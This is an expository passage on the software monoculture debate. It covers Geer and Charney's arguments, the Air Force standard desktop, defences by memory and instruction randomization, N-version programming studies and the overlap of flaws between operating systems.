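Aucsmith also objected to the cost of diversity. In his reply to Geer, printed in *Monoculture* in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, he wrote that businesses standardise their hardware and software to save on purchase, operation and maintenance, and that security is only one of the things they have to weigh. Many also write their own programs, which they would have to rewrite for each additional system. He added that airlines standardise their aircraft for the same reasons, rather than flying as many types as they can in case a design fault grounds one of them.

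Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist and a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, also compared relying on one software supplier to running an airline with one type of plane when he debated Geer in Boston on 30 June 2004. Southwest Airlines flew only Boeing 737s, so any of its pilots or mechanics could work on any of its planes. If the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737, Southwest would have nothing to fly, and it accepted that risk in return for the savings. According to *Usenix*, a news report on the debate (Krazit, 2004), Charney argued that a business that buys from a single supplier can likewise install patches more easily and does not have to train its staff on other systems.

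Industry analysts disagreed about whether companies should run more than one operating system. Michael Gartenberg of Jupiter Research warned that a business with several operating systems would bear the security costs of all of them (Olavsrud, 2003, *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*). He accepted using Macintoshes where they did a job better, but said the last thing computer departments needed was "affirmative action for minority operating systems". RedMonk agreed that a second system would give staff a second set of flaws to watch for. But Gartner, another research firm, had just advised companies to run other platforms in certain areas as a defence against attacks on Windows.

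Ranum thought cost also explained why Windows had won. Writing in the magazine of USENIX, a professional association for people who build and run computer systems, he argued that customers had chosen Windows because it behaved consistently on a wide range of hardware. He said developers liked it for the same reason, whereas code for Unix and Linux needed careful adjustment to run on every version. Ranum insisted that this was an argument about business, but it also bears on the 2003 report. If customers and developers want uniformity, Microsoft's business practices are only part of the reason it came about.

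Geer acknowledged in the Boston speech that diversity was "neither cheap nor easy" for anyone starting from where things stood in 2004, but said that insecurity would cost more. He had argued in *Monoculture* that uniformity also has a hidden cost. Growing a single crop takes ever more fertiliser and pesticide, and the equivalent in computing is the labour of the administrators who keep vulnerable machines running. Neither he nor his critics put figures on these costs.

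The comparison with Southwest leaves out the harm to other people. If regulators ground the 737, Southwest bears most of the loss, whereas an infected computer goes on to attack other people's computers. Geer made this point in Boston. Krazit quotes him as saying, "I don't care what you get. I just don't want it." Geer said that some companies and individuals will always fail to patch, and that attackers can use their machines to cause havoc across the Internet.

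Southwest's policy is also safe for travellers only because other airlines fly other planes. Similarly, each company could run a single operating system while its industry as a whole ran several. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, a column by the software developer Mike Gunderloy, asked whether a company's staff could protect eight different web servers and five different databases better than one of each. They probably could not, but the 2003 report's 50 percent limit applied to a whole government or critical industry, so one bank could have used only Windows and its neighbour only Linux. The critics' analogies about training and maintenance concern variety within a company. Variety between companies creates other problems, since software makers must write for each system and the companies still need to exchange files, but these are probably smaller for each user.

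### Counting the flaws in other systems

Gartenberg also argued that any popular operating system will attract attackers, and that "monoculture has nothing to do with it". He said that 16 of the 29 security advisories CERT/CC issued in 2002 involved Linux or open source products. He added that viruses had regularly plagued Macintosh users in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was in double digits.

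The count of advisories shows that the alternatives to Windows also had serious flaws, but not which system was safer. Each advisory counts once, whether the flaw is in a thousand computers or ten million, and "open source products" covers the work of many unconnected groups of programmers. The count also leaves out how often attackers used the flaws.

Diversity can help even if the second system has as many flaws as the first, so long as the flaws are different. Of the 29 advisories, 16 involved open source products and 13 did not. A company with both kinds of system might have had to deal with all 29, which was what worried Gartenberg, but many of them would have affected only some of its computers. RedMonk shared most of his doubts but noticed this gap in his argument. The case for a mixture was largely that a company can carry on working if its systems fail on different days.

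Geer agreed that attackers follow popularity. "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad," he told Olavsrud's publication. If popular systems draw attacks, that is a reason not to let one system become far more popular than the rest. But the Macintosh example is a problem for Geer's remedy. If a share of little more than ten percent was enough to interest virus writers, two systems with half the market each would both be worth attacking.

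Popularity does not fully explain attacks on software either. Gunderloy pointed out that Apache, an open source web server, ran more websites than Microsoft's IIS but had not suffered similar worms. ADTmag's column attributed this to Microsoft's "rather shoddy software" and to the number of clever people who disliked the company. Gunderloy said the same of sendmail, the widely used mail program, but overlooked the Internet worm of 1988, which got into many machines through it. Still, the contrast between Apache and IIS is a reason for both sides to consider a program's quality as well as its market share when judging its safety.

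### Two platforms or millions

Charney's best argument in Boston was against diversity as a remedy. He asked the audience to imagine a world divided equally between Windows and Linux. Someone who wanted to bring down the network could write one attack that worked on both, or release two attacks at once, according to notes by the blogger cdevers (2004) in *USENIX '04*.

Charney observed that Slammer had caused great disruption while infecting less than 0.2 percent of the machines on the Internet, according to *Monoculture Debate*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Charney concluded that if so few machines could do so much harm, operating systems would have to be diversified "not into two but into millions", as eWeek quoted him.

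A Google employee in the audience supported Charney from experience. Google ran several platforms, but an attack by Windows machines elsewhere could still swamp its Unix servers and use up its bandwidth. Geer could only suggest limiting each machine's bandwidth, a sensible measure but one unrelated to diversity.

One of Felten's readers went further and argued that diversity might make the Internet more vulnerable. If Windows, the Macintosh and Linux each had a third of the market, and a worm that took over any one of them could flood the whole Internet, an attacker would need a suitable flaw in only one of the three. The Internet might then be three times as vulnerable as before. Felten accepted this for attacks that flood the network, but thought diversity would help a little against an attack that wiped hard disks, because a worm that destroyed data on Windows machines would leave data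 on the others intact, even if it clogged the network as it spread. He considered both effects secondary because no operating system was anywhere near secure enough.

Slammer is therefore good evidence about flooding but not about damage to the infected machines. Charney also assumed that attacking two systems would be easy, but an attacker needs a usable flaw in both at the same time and an exploit for each. Geer thought that greater variety would raise the skill an attacker needs and so reduce the number of attackers. Neither speaker offered evidence of how much harder it would be to attack two systems.

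Another problem, which Lipner and Schmidt had identified, is that systems from apparently independent suppliers may contain the same code. Many versions of Unix and Linux used the same programs for looking up Internet addresses (BIND), sending mail (sendmail) and transferring files (ftpd). A flaw in one of them put many suppliers' customers at risk, including some who would not have known they depended on it. This is a sounder objection to a second operating system than Charney's, because the attacker would not have to do any extra work.

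Nobody could write and sell a million operating systems, so only machines that vary their own software could supply the millions of variants Charney demanded. When the moderator, Avi Rubin, asked Geer how he would promote diversity, Geer suggested using some of computers' growing power to give every machine a different instruction set, the basic commands its processor carries out. Charney said in closing that the solution Geer wanted was 50 to 100 years away. In March 2006 Microsoft announced a more modest version of the idea, code-scrambling that would make Windows Vista harder for worms to attack, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

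### Theft and tampering

As a prosecutor, Charney had sorted computer crimes into attacks on confidentiality (reading data without permission), integrity (altering it) and availability (putting a system out of action). He argued that uniformity was not really the problem in cases of theft or tampering. In one such case, a 75-cent error in the accounts led to the discovery of a Soviet espionage ring. Spies want to keep using what they have found, so they stay quiet and have little use for a worm that infects millions of computers.

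This objection gained force as spying became more common. *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons*, a 2010 commentary from the security research firm Securosis, said corporate espionage had become a bigger threat than attacks that flood a network. It argued that hackers would need more time for each system if software were more varied, but they would still get in. It cited Stuxnet, a recently discovered attack on industrial control equipment, as proof that obscure software is no safer than common software.

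Charney was right about attacks on a single target, since a company does not protect a file on a Windows computer by buying Linux for the office next door. But someone spying on a thousand organisations benefits if they all run the same system, because one secret exploit will work on all of them. In his closing remarks, Geer said that professional attackers were surely grateful for how widely they could use each unknown flaw in a monoculture. Stuxnet is also better evidence for his view than for Securosis's, because its makers used unpublished flaws in Windows to reach the obscure equipment.

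### The debate in Boston

Geer and Charney debated the question "Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?" at USENIX's annual technical conference. Charney was the outsider there, since Geer was a former president of USENIX and eWeek described an audience in shirts with Linux logos. The speakers could not question each other, which Geer later regretted in a comment on Felten's post.

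Rubin asked Geer and Charney to state their positions in one sentence each. According to CITP, Geer said that monoculture is a danger to security, and Charney said that the remedy Geer and his allies proposed would do little if anything to make people more secure. The blogger cdevers recorded Geer's answer as "In any ecosystem, diversity promotes health" and Charney's as "Forcing diversity doesn't solve the problem." In both accounts, the two positions are compatible.

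Rubin called for a show of hands before and after the debate. Felten saw most people side with Geer at the start and only a few with Charney. By the end Geer had lost some support and Charney had gained some, but Geer still had a very clear majority. Krazit estimated that about two-thirds of a few hundred people favoured more diversity, and cdevers thought the audience was overwhelmingly on Geer's side at first and only slightly less so afterwards. None of the three reported an exact count. Felten thought opinion had moved because Charney was the more practised debater and because many listeners were hearing his arguments for the first time. Geer's majority is weak evidence that he was right, because the audience was so friendly to him from the start.

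Perry Metzger, who co-wrote the report, asked the most pointed question from the floor. He said that Charney had talked about his years as a prosecutor and had mostly avoided the problem a monoculture creates. Nobody claimed that diversity would fix everything, Metzger said, but he asked whether Charney really meant that having only Windows machines made anything safer from worms. Charney did not answer that question. He said that old, unpatched versions of Windows were bad and that customers should work out where diversity would bring them the greatest gain, thereby conceding that it brings a gain somewhere.

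Ranum asked Geer why he had singled out Microsoft and not the Intel instruction set or the dominant web browser, and whether this was just another rant against the company. Geer said that the data supported his analysis, which was a weak answer because his own definition of a monoculture could also cover the instruction set and the browser. According to cdevers's notes, Geer told Rubin that system-wide failures become much more likely once one system has more than 50 percent of the whole, "or possibly, 43%". The notes do not explain either number.

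Geer later wrote that Charney had in effect accepted the danger and changed the question to whether Geer had an alternative. This is mostly fair, although Charney also said that Windows machines were more varied than people thought. Felten raised his hand for both positions in both polls. He thought Geer was right that monoculture is dangerous and Charney was right that its critics had no compelling remedy.

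Felten hoped that competition would help. Consumers have a reason to switch to less common products, because attackers are less likely to target them, and he suspected that in a properly working market the problem would solve itself. Seltzer was less hopeful in *Is Computer Monoculture the Way of the World*, a column for eWeek. He argued that most people avoided systems such as Linux because they were ill-suited to their work, and that it would be hard to persuade buyers to choose something else for the public good. Both describe a real motive. Someone who leaves Windows gains some safety and also makes the next Windows worm slightly less harmful to everybody else, but gets nothing in return for protecting others. Competition would therefore produce more diversity than existed in 2004, though probably less than would be best for everyone.

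### Schneier changes his mind

Bruce Schneier had signed the 2003 report, and Ranum had written an essay attacking it. In November 2010, the magazine *Information Security* had both men return to the subject. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier restated the original argument, said it made sense "as far as it goes", and named three flaws.

He now agreed with Ranum that computers are less alike than potatoes. Two machines with the same operating system sit in different networks, behind different firewalls, with different patches and antivirus programs. The Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent. He also thought the cost of diversity had been played down. Running half Windows and half Linux would not double a company's costs, because some of the expertise overlaps, but one system "locked down by experts"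 would be far more secure than two run by less expert staff. He wrote that two systems are little better than one, whereas South American farmers get their protection from hundreds of varieties of potato. A network is about as secure as its weakest part, so a second system could even make things worse by giving attackers another target.

Schneier still held the central claim that monoculture is dangerous and diversity is important, and that one exploit can affect everyone who uses the same operating system, application or protocol. He went further than Geer by including protocols. But he no longer thought that adding a second operating system was a good way to deal with the danger, and he thought protecting the existing infrastructure mattered more. Without the idea of adding a second system, little is left of the case for the 50 percent limit. In his summary, he repeated the 2003 report's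 claim that Microsoft was the most dangerous creator of monocultures, without defending or withdrawing it.

Readers debated these concessions when Schneier posted the essay on his blog in *Software Monoculture*. One asked why the comparison assumed experts for the single system but ordinary administrators for the pair. An administrator who had worked with 30,000 servers replied, in effect, that this was realistic. He had never met anyone who could keep up with both Windows and Unix, and he put the cost of running both at triple or more. Another reader disagreed and blamed laziness, saying that most of the Linux administrators he knew could manage Windows properly too. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that Schneier's comparison is fair for companies that struggle to hire good staff and less fair for others.

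The rule about the weakest part applies more narrowly than Schneier allowed. It holds when an intruder needs only one way in, for example to steal data that every machine can reach, but not when the aim is to keep working. One reader recalled a McAfee antivirus update that mistook part of Windows for a virus and made his organisation's Windows machines useless. The staff got by on their few Linux and Mac computers. A second system helps a great deal in such a case, because the organisation can keep working if any part of its network survives.

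Judging by the points Securosis picked out, Ranum's half of the exchange repeated much of his earlier case. He argued that organisations patch at different rates, that some systems are only loosely connected to others or sit inside "walled gardens", and that the analogies with living things are bad. He added that attackers had been breaking into systems every week for 15 years, and the Internet was still running. Securosis thought this last point was the strong one, and explained it by saying that companies are much better at recovering from disasters, by restoring data from backups and installing the patch, than at preventing them.

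That is good evidence about ordinary attacks, which companies had by then survived many times, but weaker evidence about what worried Geer most, a mass attack through a secret flaw. Such an attack could be rare enough not to have happened in 15 years, and recovery would be slower than usual if the machines needed for repairs were also down.

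## The case for one well-managed system with automatic variation

Geer wanted organisations to run several operating systems, and his critics wanted them to run one system well. An organisation can also run one system whose copies differ internally, so that its administrators manage a single product while an attacker faces many versions of it. Security researchers developed this position in response to the US Air Force's decision to make its desktop computers as alike as possible.

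### The Air Force's standard desktop

In 2004 the Air Force merged its software contracts, which once numbered as many as 38, into a single agreement with Microsoft for about 525,000 computers. John Gilligan, the Air Force's chief information officer, expected to save $100 million but said security was the main reason for the change, as Lopez reported in *New agreement will strengthen network security*. Contractors and local bases had each set up the software in their own way, which left "thousands of separate configurations" and made patching slow.

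The Air Force then designed a standard desktop with help from the National Security Agency and Microsoft. It had fixed versions of Windows XP, Office and Internet Explorer, with the firewall switched on and no administrator rights for ordinary users. *Air Force Progress in Implementing Standard Desktop Configurations* (Heitkamp, 2007) reports that more than 425,000 of 510,198 PCs ran it by April 2007. The Air Force had granted a few exceptions, which covered more than 50,000 PCs, so even a military service could not make all its computers the same. In March 2007 the White House budget office told every federal agency to adopt common security settings for Windows, and the Air Force's programme became the model (Route Fifty, *DOD's standards bearer*, 2008).

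Some security experts feared that the Air Force was building a monoculture on purpose. On 30 October 2007, 18 speakers met in Virginia at the Air Force's request to consider the risk. They included Stephanie Forrest and specialists from Microsoft, Google and the NSA. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, wrote up the findings in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). (Fred Schneider is not the Bruce Schneier who signed the 2003 report.) The speakers considered only the security of desktop computers, not servers, costs or training.

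### Configuration, technology and trust

Birman and Schneider sorted attacks by who had introduced the weakness. A configuration attack exploits a mistake by an administrator or user, such as leaving a file-sharing service open to the Internet without a password. A technology attack, such as Blaster, exploits a mistake by the software's programmers. A trust attack exploits a network designer's bad assumption about which machines or programs are trustworthy. The workshop's example was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script on a website and a visitor's browser runs it because it trusts the site.

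A monoculture reduces configuration attacks because experts can carefully choose one set of settings and lock it. If 1,000 machines each have their own settings, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake, the chance that none has one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An attacker who searches will almost certainly find a way in. Bruce Schneier used similar reasoning in 2010 when he preferred one system locked down by experts. The drawback is that any mistake in the standard settings is on every machine.

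Technology attacks are more dangerous in a monoculture because, as Geer argued, an exploit for one copy works on the rest. Birman and Schneider expected attackers to turn to these attacks once the more easily exploited configuration mistakes were gone, so the Air Force's success with its settings would increase the danger.

Software variety makes trust attacks easier. Organisations often group their computers into enclaves, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. If the machines in an enclave run different software, an attacker can break into the weakest and use that trust to reach the others. This is a serious objection to adding a second operating system, but much of the problem comes from the trust itself. If machines inside the enclave had to prove they were authorised to use each service, taking over one of them would help an attacker much less.

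The experts lacked important evidence about how common each class of attack was. They believed that configuration attacks were the most frequent, and thought the NSA probably had the figures, but nobody gave them any. Schneider's report therefore made its advice conditional, stating that a monoculture is the right choice for anyone who believes that configuration errors are a significant problem. It also warned that a hostile state has no reason to use subtle attacks while obvious ones still work, so even good figures for 2007 would have been a poor guide to later years. The frequency of a class of attack also doesn't show how much harm it does, since Blaster, a single technology attack, infected millions of computers.

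Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with its standard desktop and to move quickly from Windows XP to Vista, which places parts of the operating system at random positions in memory. They also wanted the Air Force to press other software makers to add similar variation. In the longer term, they recommended that it redesign its enclaves so that machines trusted one another less, and that it fund research into varying software automatically and measuring the benefit. They wrote that the monoculture carried a serious risk without such steps.

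Birman and Schneider (2009) went further in a journal article, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*. They wrote that the common view of monocultures as exceptionally open to malicious software "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a "very sensible defense". Their conclusion depends on how well the automatic variation works, so it does not defend Windows as it stood in 2003.

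### Random wherever the choice is arbitrary

Artificial diversity means automatically making random changes to copies of a program so that they differ internally but behave alike. A programming language specifies what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where to store a variable or which of two unrelated steps to run first. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, normally settle these details the same way every time. Legitimate users gain little from that consistency, but attackers rely on it, so in 1997 Forrest and colleagues proposed making these choices at random.

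They listed many things that a computer could vary, including the order of instructions, the layout of memory and the names of system files. They preferred changes made when a program loads, because these cost less than producing a separate version for every machine and far less than paying programmers to write the same software several times.

In a small experiment, they altered gcc, a widely used compiler, so that whenever a program set aside more than 16 bytes on the stack (the memory that holds the working data of the functions now running), it added between 8 and 64 extra bytes, in steps of eight. This defeated a known attack on a Linux printing program, and two test programs ran at about the same speed as before. An attacker could soon have guessed the right amount of padding, since there were only eight possibilities, but the experiment showed that a compiler could add variation with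 little loss of speed.

### Why an exploit needs an address

Every location in a computer's memory has a numeric address. In a buffer overflow such as the one Blaster used, the excess data spills into neighbouring memory. That memory may hold the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends. The attacker replaces it with the address of code that helps the attack. When all copies of a program have the same memory layout, the attacker can find this address on one machine and use it on all the others.

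Address-space layout randomization (ASLR) removes this convenience. When a program starts, the operating system shifts each large block of its memory by a random distance. These blocks include the stack, the heap (memory the program requests as it runs) and the libraries of functions that many programs share. As *Oreo* (2024) explains, each block fills only a small part of the region in which it can move. A wrong guess therefore usually points to memory with nothing in it, and the program crashes.

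The protection this gives depends on the number of possible positions. With 16 random bits, there are 65,536. If the layout stays the same, an attacker who can keep guessing can try each position once and will need about 32,768 tries on average. Changing the layout after every try only doubles that average, because the attacker loses only the ability to rule out positions already tried.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, carried out such an attack on the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine. They first added a flaw to Apache, modelled on a real one in an Oracle product. Apache hands incoming requests to child processes, and when one crashes it starts another with the same memory layout. For each guess, the attackers made Apache jump to the supposed address of a library function that pauses the program. A wrong guess crashed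 the child process and closed the connection at once, while a right one made the connection hang for 16 seconds. The attackers then knew how far the system had shifted the library, could work out the address of every other function in it, and used one of them to take control.

In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average and 810 seconds at most. The average works out to about 150 guesses a second if the trials needed the expected number of guesses. The Stanford team concluded that on 32-bit machines this kind of randomization only slowed worms down a little.

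A critic on Dailydave, a security mailing list, objected that the conditions were ideal for the attacker. The two computers shared a fast local network, Apache allowed 150 connections at once, and a peculiarity of Apache's stack meant the attackers did not have to guess another 24 bits. These are fair reasons not to apply the 216-second figure to other programs. But even if the attack had been a hundred times slower over the Internet, it would have taken only six hours.

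The conclusion about worms depends on how the worm behaves. A worm that made one guess at each of a million machines would break into about 15. If it instead kept trying each machine until it succeeded, it would infect nearly all of them, but it would need tens of thousands of tries per machine, where Slammer needed one.

Watching for crashes offers limited protection. Shacham and colleagues pointed out that no administrator could diagnose the problem within 216 seconds, and that if a program shuts a server down after a few crashes, anyone can take the server offline. If the program reacts only to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and succeed in two or three days. The Stanford team thought the best remedy was to move to 64-bit processors, which should leave at least 40 bits for randomization. At 150 guesses a second, guessing 40 bits would take more than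 a century.

Vista, which the workshop recommended to the Air Force, used far fewer random bits. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, it used only 8 to place a program's main code, which allowed 256 possible positions. Geer told eWeek in 2006 that Microsoft's plan to randomize Vista gave him a sense of "total vindication". The plan did show that Microsoft accepted that identical copies were a danger, but Microsoft chose Forrest's remedy of randomizing each copy rather than a mixture of operating systems.

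### Secret instructions and paired programs

In instruction-set randomization, the idea Geer raised in the Boston debate, each computer scrambles a program's instructions with a secret key and unscrambles them just before the processor runs them. An attacker who inserts new code does not know the key, so unscrambling turns that code into nonsense and the program soon crashes.

Repeated guessing defeated this defence too. In *Where's the FEEB?*, Sovarel, Evans and Paul (2005) showed how to work out enough of the key to infect a protected server in about six minutes. Operating systems also began refusing to run anything stored as data, so attackers turned to reusing code that was already in the program. *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* gives both developments as reasons why the technique lost its appeal. A secret instruction set doesn't stop attackers from reusing code, because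 the computer has already scrambled that code correctly. It would not have stopped the attack on Apache, which worked in this way.

*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a defense that doesn't rely on a secret, so attackers gain nothing by guessing. The system runs two versions of a program side by side and gives both the same input. In one version every valid address begins with a 0, and in the other every valid address begins with a 1. An attacker who supplies a complete address must begin it with one or the other, so at least one version will crash, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. A monitor holds back all output until both versions have made the same request to the operating system, and restarts them if their requests differ.

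The drawback is that the computer does most of its work twice. Cox and colleagues found that responses took 18 percent longer on a lightly loaded web server, and that a fully loaded one served 48 percent less data. The paired addresses also don't stop attacks that use only relative positions ("40 bytes further on"), since these are the same in both versions. The design is interesting for the monoculture debate because the variation lies within each machine. Every computer in the world could run the same pair of programs, and an attack of the kind the pair detects would fail on all of them.

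### What variation leaves exposed

Artificial diversity offers only a probability of stopping an attack, except in designs like the paired programs. *On Kernel's Safety in the Spectre Era (Extended Version)* (2024) proves that, with a suitable scheme for randomizing the layout of an operating system's core, the chance of a successful attack approaches zero as the range of addresses grows. But real address ranges are finite, and attackers do not always have to guess. If a program leaks one address, the attacker can calculate the other addresses in that block. Timing can also reveal the layout. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) cites a finding that one timing measurement narrowed 45 percent of randomized functions to a short list of candidates.

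A failed attack still tends to crash the program. For a company with confidential files, a crash is much better than a break-in, but it is a poor result for an emergency call centre. Schneider's report noted that the Air Force also needs its systems to keep running in combat. A worm whose attack failed on every server it reached could still crash them all. Randomization therefore does more against theft and tampering than against the sudden, widespread outage that worried Geer most.

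Artificial diversity does not stop attacks that use a program's intended behaviour, because it deliberately preserves that behaviour. A stolen password works on every copy of a program, however its memory is laid out. SoBig.F, which arrived as an email attachment, would have spread just as well among randomized computers. Randomization also does not correct design errors in shared standards, and workshop participants were especially worried about web standards that give downloaded scripts too much power.

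Variation also takes away some of the convenience of a single product, because programmers find it harder to trace a fault when the layout differs on every machine. No one has settled how to measure what the variation achieves, either. The workshop asked for such a measure in 2007, and 12 years later *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (Coffman and Gearhart, 2019) reported that researchers still had no accepted method.

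Coffman and Gearhart suggested counting the code fragments an attacker could reuse. They compiled each of about 100 standard Unix programs in 100 different ways, then checked how many of these fragments stayed at the same address across a group of versions. When they shuffled the order of functions, 26 percent of the fragments were common to two versions and 8 percent to sixteen. With the other methods they tried, less than 5 percent were common to all versions in the larger groups. Because many attacks need only 10 to 20 fragments, they judged that these methods came close to stopping such attacks outright.

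### What current systems use

All the main desktop operating systems now randomize memory addresses. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) gives the number of random bits for three of them. The last two columns below are calculated from the figures for shared libraries, using the same arithmetic as for the Apache attack.

| System | Stack (bits) | Heap (bits) | Libraries (bits) | Average guesses, libraries | Time at 150 guesses a second |
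|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 19 | 24 | 19 | 262,144 | 29 minutes |
| Linux (64-bit) | 22 | 13 | 28 | 134 million | 10 days |
| macOS | 16 | 14 | 16 | 32,768 | 4 minutes |

The times assume that the program restarts with the same layout after every crash and that its owner does not notice. Many programs do not behave this way, and the number of bits varies with version and settings, so the table is only a rough guide. But all the bit counts are well below the 40 that Shacham and colleagues expected from 64-bit machines. Randomization on today's desktops works well against an attacker who gets a few tries, but on some systems it is weak against one who gets thousands.

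Some newer software has gone back to identical copies. Cloud companies can run a program as a unikernel, which combines it with just enough of an operating system to do one job. Wollman and Hastings (2026) report in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization* that unikernels often leave out randomization, and that separate copies of one unikernel, OSv, had almost the same memory layout. They randomized the positions of the program and its stacks with few changes to the code.

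Shipping a different version of a program to every customer is still uncommon. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) attributes this partly to a shortage of people who understand compilers well enough and partly to the speed required, since a defender may have to change a system within seconds to stay ahead of an attacker. It proposes that AI agents generate the versions and decide when to switch between them. *PatchyBFT* (2026) uses language models to diversify systems that run several copies of a service to keep it working if some copies fail. Both approaches would make variety easier to produce, though versions written by one model might share the same mistakes.

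### Identical copies that warn one another

*Application Communities*, a paper by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis of Columbia University, treats a large population of identical programs as a means of defence rather than a weakness. In their test system, checking everything a program did for signs of attack made it run about 30 times slower. But if thousands of computers run the same program, each can check a small part of it and alert the others when something goes wrong. The others then check that part too. If the fault occurs again, they undo its effects and make the affected function report an ordinary error. This let the program carry on in more than 88 percent of the cases tested.

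Each member slows down less as the community grows. Apache servers each lost 73 percent of their speed in a community of 15, but only 6 percent in a community of nearly 16,000.

A large community would be slow to detect a new attack, however. If only one server in a community of 16,000 monitors the part of the program that contains the flaw, an attack that strikes servers at random will hit about 8,000 of them, on average, before it reaches that one. Locasto and colleagues assign more servers to monitor the parts of a program that look risky, but even with ten monitoring the flawed part, the attack would still hit about 1,500 on average before being detected. The warning would then have to spread faster than the attack, and Slammer reached most of its victims within ten minutes. The method looks better suited to accidental faults and slow attacks than to fast worms.

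In *Homogeneity as an Advantage*, Briesemeister, Dawson and colleagues proposed a similar system, VERNIER, in which computers with the same software diagnose faults together and share the remedy. Such systems can probably work alongside randomization, because a warning can name the faulty function, which every copy contains, instead of its address in memory. But the computers must be able to rely on one another's warnings, and an attacker who controlled a few of them might send false alarms. Locasto and colleagues left open how a community should deal with members it cannot trust.

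## Would a second operating system stop an attacker?

Geer and his co-authors wanted a mixture of operating systems because an exploit written for one should fail on another. The mixture helps only if programs by different people have different flaws. The critics could name code that several systems shared, such as the mail program sendmail, but a few examples do not show how common such sharing is. Even if the flaws are all different, an attacker may look for one in each system.

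### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

Engineers had studied this question long before the debate about Windows. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions in parallel and uses the majority answer. Some systems run only two versions and raise an alarm if they disagree. Swedish State Railways did this with its signalling around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the two programs gave different results. As with spare servers, the expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

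Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had tested heavily.

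Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

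About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. One explanation from Knight and Leveson was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

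In their figures, the average program failed on about 702 inputs in a million. Across all 351 possible pairs, both programs failed on an average of 13 inputs in a million. That is about 36 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently, but still less than a fiftieth of the failure rate for a single program.

The experiment used short programs, mostly inexperienced programmers and a single problem. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming still criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work.

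Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Each of 23 AI models received the original specification and was asked to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Changing the language hardly helped. Shape of Code counted between 424 and 426 joint failures within each language, so programs in all three must have failed on nearly the same inputs. Even so, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the possible trios never failed.

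Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused the shared faults they found. If Ron and colleagues are right, part of the overlap in failures comes from programmers working from the same specification. Windows and Linux should have less of this overlap, because they were not written from one specification.

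### Flaws that operating systems share

In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues studied 11 real server operating systems. They used the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, which lists the products that each known flaw affects. They collected the entries for these systems from 1994 to September 2010, discarded those that were disputed or too vague, and sorted the remaining 1,887 flaws by hand according to the part of the system affected. They then counted the flaws listed for both systems in each of the 55 possible pairs.

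The table gives seven of those pairs. The last column leaves out flaws in bundled applications and flaws that an attacker cannot use over a network.

| Pair | All shared flaws | Remote flaws outside applications |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 253 | 81 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 61 | 11 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (both BSD Unix) | 53 | 32 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 13 | 4 |
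| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 9 | 3 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2000 | 2 | 1 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 0 | 0 |

The database listed 481 flaws in Windows 2000 and 369 in Red Hat, but only two affected both. Two versions of Windows overlapped far more, with nearly three-quarters of the flaws in Windows 2003 also present in Windows 2000. More than half of the 55 pairs of operating systems shared at most one flaw of the kind in the last column.

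A few flaws were much more widespread. One affected nine of the eleven systems because it lay in the design of TCP. Two others affected six systems each, because those systems implemented the same network protocols similarly.

Garcia and colleagues also checked whether records of past flaws could help a buyer choose operating systems. They imagined a service running on four servers that keeps giving correct answers as long as an attacker controls no more than one. Based on records up to 2005, the best uniform choice was Debian on all four, and the most diverse choice was Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. Between 2006 and 2010, nine remote flaws would each have exposed all four Debian servers. In the mixed set, only one flaw would have exposed more than one server, and it would have exposed two.

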